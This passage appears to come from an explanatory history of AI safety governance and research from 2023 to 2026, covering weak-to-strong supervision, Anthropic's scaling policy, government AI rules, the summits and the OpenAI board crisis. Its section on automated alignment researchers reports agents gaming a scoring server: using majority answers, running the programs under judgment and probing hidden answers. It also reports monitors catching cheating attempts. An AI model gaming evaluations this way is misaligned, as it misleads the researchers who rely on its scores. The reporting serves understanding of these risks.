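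This plan had alarmed Yudkowsky in March, and it does look circular, because the automated researcher must be trustworthy before anyone has finished the research on making AI trustworthy. OpenAI hoped to avoid this problem by starting at about human level, where people can still check the work. Whether that succeeds depends partly on how much a strong model can learn from a supervisor weaker than itself, which is an empirical question.

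### Can a weak supervisor train a stronger model?

Nobody could test this on superhuman models in 2023, so Burns and colleagues moved the whole problem down a level. A small model played the part of the human supervisor and a large one played the superhuman student. The experiment had three steps:

1. Train the small model on a task with correct answers, then have it label new examples. Some of its labels are wrong.
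2. Train the large model on those flawed labels.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find out how well it could have done.

The result is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − weak supervisor's score) / (best possible score − weak supervisor's score)

In an invented example, a small model gets 60% of answers right, and a large model gets 90% right when it learns from correct answers. If the large model gets 75% right after learning from the small model's labels, PGR is (75 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 0.5. PGR would be 0 if the large model just copied the small model's answers, including its mistakes, and 1 if it did as well as when it learned from correct answers.

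There was some reason to expect the large model to do more than copy its supervisor, because it had already learned a great deal about language and code in its first training. The supervisor may only need to indicate which task the model should do, rather than teach it how. The team tested models from the GPT-4 family, whose training compute differed by up to a factor of ten million, on 22 language datasets, chess puzzles and the comparisons OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward model.

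The student models consistently outperformed the weaker models that supervised them. On the language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the performance gap when trained on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The team then added a term to the training objective that encouraged the student to make confident predictions, even when they contradicted doubtful labels from the supervisor. This raised the share of the gap recovered to nearly 80% and brought GPT-4's performance close to that of GPT-3.5.

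The results were worst on the reward-model data, the closest of the three tasks to how developers align models. No method worked well on all three tasks, and Burns and colleagues took the remaining gap as evidence that plain human feedback would probably scale poorly to superhuman models.

They also named two ways the real problem may be harder. A superhuman model will be very good at predicting human judgments, so it could easily learn to imitate human errors, whereas GPT-4 was unlikely to have learned how a small model errs. GPT-4's initial training data also included human answers to similar problems, while superhuman knowledge may not appear in the training data and may be harder to draw out. PGR is also limited because computing it requires correct answers, and there may be none for a task that no human can judge.

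### How the Superalignment team ended

OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, ten months after announcing it. Sutskever, who had voted to fire Altman the previous November and had not returned to work since, left the company that month. Leike resigned within days, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled for compute. OpenAI moved the remaining staff of about 25 to other work.

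Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune that it never received anything close to the promised 20%. Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team got a much smaller share in the company's quarterly budgets, and that managers routinely turned down its requests for extra capacity. Five of the sources said the shortage grew worse after the fight over Altman's job, while another said it had existed from the beginning. All spoke anonymously, and some stood to lose their jobs or their shares. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's questions. The central claim is credible because the sources agree with one another and with what Leike wrote under his own name.

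OpenAI's pledge was loosely worded. It referred to compute secured by July 2023, so the promised amount would shrink as a share of the total as the company bought more chips. One source told Kahn that nobody had explained how to count it. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the last year. To check whether OpenAI kept the pledge, outsiders would have needed figures on how it divided its compute, and it published none. Anthropic published a snapshot of its own allocation in September 2026, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

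### Automated alignment researchers in 2026

Leike joined Anthropic soon after leaving OpenAI and took the idea of an automated alignment researcher with him. In April 2026, he and his colleagues reported in *Automated Alignment Researchers* that they had set AI agents to work on the weak-to-strong problem. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 each had a workspace, access to a shared forum for their findings and to a server that returned a PGR score for each attempt, and a vague suggestion about where to start. The supervisor model had half a billion parameters and the student had four billion, both tiny by 2026 standards.

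Two human researchers had spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five more days, after working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000. Their best method also worked on data they had not practised on, with a PGR of 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. The second-best method did well in mathematics but made coding worse.

The 0.97 is probably too high. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues let the agents make unlimited attempts at the same test, so the agents could gradually fit their methods to it. The mathematics and coding scores are better evidence that the agents had found something general. The researchers also tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. That method estimates where the supervisor's labels are likely to be wrong and corrects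 them using the student's own judgement. On the production data, that judgement was too weak to correct much, and the half-point improvement was within the noise.

Some agents tried to game the scoring. In mathematics, one found that the most common answer to a problem was usually right and told the student to pick it, ignoring the supervisor. In coding, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge. Others worked out hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score went up. Wen and colleagues had predicted none of these tricks, and agents found new ones after the researchers patched the old ones. The researchers disqualified the entries they caught. This is the most worrying result for OpenAI's original plan, because it involved a single number that people could check, and most questions in alignment research have no such number.

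Anthropic went further in a follow-up in August 2026. It gave agents ten kinds of misbehaviour to train out of a model, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and measured how much of the gap to a perfect benchmark score they closed. The agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap without harming the abilities that Anthropic checked. On deception they closed 85%, while proposals by six experienced human researchers closed an average of 20%. The researchers had at most eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing results.

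The company then had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, before most of its alignment training. In 60 hours Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is better evidence for the 2023 plan than the April study, since a weaker model improved a stronger one at production scale. But the evidence is still limited to benchmarks, and some failures may be too rare or too new for any benchmark to include. Anthropic also did not test whether the gains survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks. A monitoring model found cheating attempts in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts, largely because the agents still tended to write down what they were doing. OpenAI's four-year deadline is July 2027.

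### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) on September 19, 2023. The company promised to pause under stated conditions, regardless of what other companies were doing, whereas the pause letter had asked every lab to pause immediately for a fixed time.

Anthropic's policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. ASL-1 was for systems that pose no meaningful catastrophic risk, such as a chess program. Anthropic placed the language models of 2023, including its own, at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon, or if it showed early signs of acting autonomously. Each level required safeguards against misuse and theft. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely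 undefined and planned to define them later.

Anthropic promised to pause if a model reached a level before the matching safeguards were ready. GovAI, a research organisation in Oxford, describes this in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* as a commitment to halt both development and deployment. To get early warning, Anthropic planned to repeat its tests after every fourfold rise in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) and at least every three months. It also wanted a sixfold buffer of compute between a model that passed the tests and one that might be dangerous.

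Anthropic loosened some details of its policy as it gained experience. In a review after the first year, it reported that one round of tests had been three days late, that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and that it could not reliably estimate the sixfold buffer. The October 2024 version dropped the buffer and doubled the interval between tests to six months. Under that version, crossing the threshold for autonomous replication, the ability ARC had looked for in GPT-4, would prompt further tests instead of stricter safeguards. In May 2025 Anthropic removed protection against sophisticated insiders from its ASL-3 security standard, arguing that too few employees could steal a model to change the risk much. It put ASL-3 safeguards into effect the same month.

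Anthropic said the policy had by then achieved much of its purpose. It said the policy had pushed the company to build filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks, and California, New York and the European Union later required developers to publish frameworks of this kind.

### Why Anthropic withdrew the promise to pause

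On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which drops the unilateral promise to pause. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and commits the company only to the first. Anthropic sets public goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap and grades itself on them. Every three to six months, it describes the dangers of its models in a Risk Report and explains why it considers them justified. In some cases, outside experts must review the report.

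Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. Thresholds had turned out to be much blurrier than it expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and stronger models arrived before such studies finished. Governments had not stepped in as Anthropic had hoped. Some safeguards for the higher levels might also be impossible for one company to achieve alone. The research organisation RAND judged that stopping the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

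The main argument in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen.

Chris Painter of METR, who had seen an early draft, told TIME that he understood the change but took it as a sign that methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with the models. He worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could grow gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm. A more basic objection is that a promise to stop matters most when stopping would put a lab at a disadvantage, and the disadvantage is greatest when rivals keep going. Anthropic has withdrawn the promise for that case. Every other lab could use the same reasoning, and none will stop if each waits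 for the others.

Anthropic kept two narrower promises to delay. It will delay if it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has its risks under control, Anthropic will match their level of control before continuing. Neither promise applies if a close competitor is careless about those risks. In April, the company added that it remains free to pause in any circumstances, as any company is.

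The new goals are at least specific enough to check, though Anthropic does the grading itself. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records one as complete in October 2026, ahead of its deadline. That goal was to develop an internal method for finding jailbreaks that matches or beats all the participants in Anthropic's public reward programme.

### The first test of the new policy

The current version, 3.4, took effect on July 8, 2026. Its most demanding threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic counts this threshold as crossed if, among other conditions, the company observes or expects twice the normal rate of progress and automation plausibly accounts for much of the increase.

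METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) recounts that METR calculated that figures in the unredacted report implied a speed-up of 1.97 times, though most of the researchers involved leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed. Five days later, on November 10, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had now met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models. Zinner points out that outsiders cannot assess those forecasts because Anthropic has not published enough of them.

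Under the 2023 policy, once a model crossed a threshold, Anthropic had to have the next level's safeguards in place or stop. Under version 3.4, Anthropic plans to do ambitious security research, keep central records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for threats, and systematically test its models' alignment. It must also get an outside review of any Risk Report on such models if it heavily redacts the public version. METR's review shows that the review requirement can lead to real public disagreement, which the 2023 policy did not guarantee.

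On November 30, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). The pause applies to release, and in the essay that announced it, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. He writes that Anthropic would stop, however, if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He wants the industry to slow down, and proposes legislation that would place outside evaluators inside the labs and limit how fast AI can improve itself. These rules would also bind Anthropic's competitors.

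## The executive order, the Bletchley summit and the OpenAI board, October to December 2023

The voluntary commitments that companies made in the summer of 2023 left each company to judge its own conduct. In the last quarter of the year, governments and OpenAI's board tried to assert their own authority over frontier AI. On October 30, President Joe Biden ordered developers to report on their most powerful models. Two days later, representatives of 28 countries and the European Union met at Bletchley Park. On November 17, OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman.

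### The reporting duty in Executive Order 14110

Most of Biden's Executive Order 14110 directed federal agencies to write guidance and study risks, but Section 4.2 placed a duty on companies. It gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require reports from any company developing, or showing an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), defined this as a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters that was, or could easily become, very good at tasks that seriously threaten security. Its examples were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against those uses.

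Companies had to tell the government about current and planned training runs, who held the model weights, and how they protected the runs and the weights. They also had to hand over red-teaming results. Until the government had written guidance for red-teaming, this meant the results of any tests a company had run related to biological weapons, software flaws, attempts to influence events, and self-replication. Anyone who owned or acquired a large computing cluster had to report its location and total power.

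Biden based the duty on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives presidents powers over private industry for national defence, so he did not need Congress. He used the law only to demand information, so a company whose model did badly in every test could still release it if it reported the results.

Commerce was to work out the exact technical conditions later. Until then, the duty applied to:

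- models trained with more than 10^26 operations;
- models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, with more than 10^23 operations;
- clusters in a single data centre, with connections faster than 100 gigabits a second, that could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second.

A cluster running at a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second would reach the model threshold of 10^26 operations in 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days. Real training runs leave much of the hardware's capacity unused, and at 40% of the maximum it would take 29 days. Epoch AI has estimated GPT-4's training compute at about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold, so training a copy of GPT-4 would not have triggered the reporting duty. The order set a numerical threshold, which the pause letter had not done, but the duty it imposed was much lighter than the pause the letter had called for.

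### What replaced the order

Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office. In June 2026 he signed Executive Order 14409, which invites developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* states that nothing in the arrangement authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks.

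Testing what a model can do measures danger more directly than counting the operations used to train it. However, these tests cover only one of the dangers in Biden's definition, and developers can decline to take part. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that gap and describes a shift from AI safety towards security against threats such as cyberattacks. It also notes that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, so the administration's approach has not been entirely voluntary.

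The European Union chose to legislate, and its negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a threshold that Epoch estimates GPT-4 exceeded. Developers of such models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. Removing these powers would take new European legislation, whereas Trump could end the American reporting duty with a signature.

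### What governments agreed at Bletchley

The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, invited about 150 people to Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre of the Second World War. On the first day, the EU and all 28 countries present, including the United States and China, agreed to a joint declaration. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) warns that frontier models have the "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". It lists problems of control and alignment among the causes and singles out risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology. The declaration is milder than the May 30 statement and doesn't mention extinction, but rival governments endorsed it.

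The Bletchley Declaration commits its signatories to little. The countries "resolve" to cooperate and "encourage" developers to be open, in whatever way suits the context, about their plans for measuring and reducing dangerous capabilities. The declaration does not limit training, set a test that models must pass, or create a body to monitor compliance. Each country may classify risks according to its own circumstances and laws. China and the United States could probably not have agreed on anything much stricter.

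On the second day, a smaller group went further and backed government testing of new models before and after release, though nobody gained the right to stop a release. The group included ten countries, the EU and ten companies or company divisions, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, but not China. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), governments "plan" to invest in testing, depending on their circumstances, and to share results where they can do so safely.

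Participants did discuss stronger measures. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) lists suggestions that governments test models early in training, that voluntary commitments become law, and that in some circumstances a model should count as dangerous until its developer proves it safe. The pause letter had asked for the same burden of proof. Participants put off all three suggestions to later summits.

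Before the summit began, more than 100 organisations, including Amnesty International and the main British and American trade union federations, signed an open letter calling it a "closed door event" that focused too much on remote existential risks and let the companies building the systems help shape the rules. They wanted governments to address present harms, such as people being fired by an algorithm or unfairly profiled for a loan, and discredited predictive policing, as Cantwell-Corn (2023) reported in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*. The declaration does mention bias, privacy and fairness, and participants argued that work on frontier risks did not rule out work on present ones. The complaint about who took part is harder to answer, because the companies whose models governments meant to test were parties to the testing agreement, while the unions said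 they had been denied proper representation.

### The institutes, the report and the later summits

Britain launched its AI Safety Institute at Bletchley to carry out the testing, and the United States set up its own. Both dropped "safety" from their names in 2025, becoming the AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The British institute was still testing unreleased models in 2026. The American institute's parent agency had signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release, but the Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements did not make the results public or cover every frontier company.

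The summit also commissioned a scientific report on frontier AI, with Yoshua Bengio as chair. His group published an interim version in May 2024 and the full *International AI Safety Report* in January 2025. A second edition followed in February 2026, after the political focus on safety that led to the report had faded.

That focus was still strong at Seoul in May 2024. Ten countries and the EU signed a declaration, and 27 countries and the EU signed a broader ministerial statement, according to the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). In the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), the smaller group also promised to coordinate its safety research.

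France, the next host, renamed the event the AI Action Summit. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* interprets "action" as the adoption of AI. China signed the joint declaration in Paris in February 2025, but Britain, which had started the series, and the United States refused. The US vice-president, JD Vance, warned that "excessive regulation" could stifle the industry (Hallam, 2025, *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*).

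A year later in New Delhi, 86 countries, again including the United States and China, endorsed a call for secure and trustworthy AI. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments in it. Leading AI companies separately endorsed two voluntary commitments, Fortune (2026) reported. The number of signatories has tripled since Bletchley, but none of the summits has produced an agreement that binds them. Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in June 2027, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit* (2026).

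### How OpenAI's board could fire its chief executive

Two weeks after Bletchley, OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. No government had that power over a frontier developer. OpenAI's nonprofit had created a for-profit arm in 2019 to raise money, but the nonprofit's board still governed both. Microsoft had invested $13 billion without getting a seat on that board. The directors' main duty was to the nonprofit's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI at least as capable as people) benefits all of humanity, and they were supposed to put that mission ahead of profit if the two conflicted.

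In November 2023 the board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, the company's president; and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, who also co-led the Superalignment team. The other three were independent directors with no shares in the company: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Sutskever and the three independent directors formed a majority.

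On Friday, November 17, they removed Altman as chief executive and director. They said publicly that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this made it harder for the board to do its job. OpenAI (2023) gave no examples. The board named the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, as interim chief executive. It also removed Brockman as chairman and expected him to stay in his job, but he resigned within hours, Fortune (2023) reported.

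Over the weekend Altman negotiated to return. In a text exchange that later became evidence in court, he asked Murati whether things were moving in a good or bad direction, and she answered, "Sam this is very bad." The talks failed, and late on Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft then announced that it had hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI department.

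More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors resigned. Microsoft's offer made the threat credible. Many employees also had money at stake, since a planned share sale valued the company at about $86 billion. Murati and Sutskever both signed, and Sutskever said publicly that he regretted his part in the firing.

On November 21 the board agreed to rehire Altman and Brockman. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats. D'Angelo stayed, and the software executive Bret Taylor and the former US treasury secretary Larry Summers joined him. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was "instrumental" in Altman's return and in choosing the new board, according to an account in ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

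The board had full legal authority over Altman but little control over the staff and computing power that made OpenAI valuable. It could have let the company collapse, and The New York Times reported that week that Toner had told executives this could be consistent with OpenAI's mission. But if most of the staff had moved to Microsoft, they would have continued the same work at a company with no such mission, so their threat to leave would have been hard to resist even for directors who cared only about safety. Altman later said in a podcast interview that the board had the legal power to fire him but that "in practice it didn't quite work", which he called a governance failure. California Insider quoted the remark in its coverage of his testimony.

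### Was the dispute about safety?

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. In March 2024 they concluded that the old board's statement had accurately described its reasons, and that the firing came from a loss of trust in Altman, not from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, or OpenAI's finances. This contradicts reports from the week of the crisis that a dangerous research breakthrough had prompted the firing. OpenAI added that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also said they had rushed the decision without a full inquiry or giving him a chance to respond.

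The review is useful evidence about the board's motives, but the new board commissioned it and published only a summary, as OODAloop (2024) noted. Outsiders could not tell what Altman had allegedly been less than candid about.

Much of the missing detail came out through a lawsuit that Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, brought against Altman and the company for abandoning its nonprofit mission. Musk's lawyers questioned Sutskever under oath on October 1, 2025. The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* records him confirming that he had put screenshots in a 52-page memo about Altman. The lawyers also asked him about talks on merging OpenAI with Anthropic, which Drew covered in *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*.

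At the trial in May 2026, Sutskever confirmed that the memo accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of pitting executives against one another. He had thought about removing Altman for about a year. He testified that Altman's conduct did not help OpenAI reach "any grand goal", including building safe AGI, according to The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). He said he later supported Altman's return to keep the company from being destroyed, so his signature on the staff letter is poor evidence that he trusted Altman again.

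Toner testified that there was "no one single cause", but described a pattern concerning Altman's "honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). Her account matches both the board's original statement and the WilmerHale summary.

Murati gave similar recorded testimony about Altman's honesty, saying that he told one person one thing and another person the opposite, and that he was "creating chaos", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). She also said that Altman had once wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board, Futurism reported.

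Altman rejected all of this, telling the court, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, listed Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley as witnesses who had sworn that Altman lied to, misled or deceived people. Altman replied that he was not aware of what they had said but did not agree, The Mendocino Voice reported.

Four witnesses are more convincing than one, but their accounts are not fully independent. Sutskever testified that he had discussed removing Altman with Murati "for a long time", and Toner said his approach to her was a starting point for the board's decision. Sutskever and Murati now run AI companies that compete with OpenAI. Still, according to the board's statement, the review and the testimony, the directors had stopped trusting what Altman told them. Nothing in these sources suggests the directors wanted to stop a particular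 model or slow OpenAI down.

Safety was still relevant, because the directors acted over candour and oversight, which they needed to judge reliably whether OpenAI was safe. A board that meets occasionally depends on its chief executive to learn what the company is building and whether the company has tested it. If Murati's account is right, an executive acting on Altman's word could have released a model without the required review.

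### The new board and Musk's lawsuit

Altman rejoined the board in March 2024. OpenAI also added three other directors, who had run or advised large companies and foundations. None of them was an AI safety researcher. It set up an anonymous hotline for whistleblowers and a board committee on its mission, which could help directors learn of problems without relying on the chief executive. In October 2025 OpenAI finished converting its for-profit arm into a more conventional company. The nonprofit kept the power to appoint the company's directors, so a future board could still fire Altman, but it would face the same difficulty if the staff and investors supported him.

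Musk had asked the court to undo that conversion and remove Altman and Brockman. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that an advisory jury found he had sued too late, and that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict and dismissed his claims. The court therefore did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission or whether Altman had misled his board. Musk said he would appeal.
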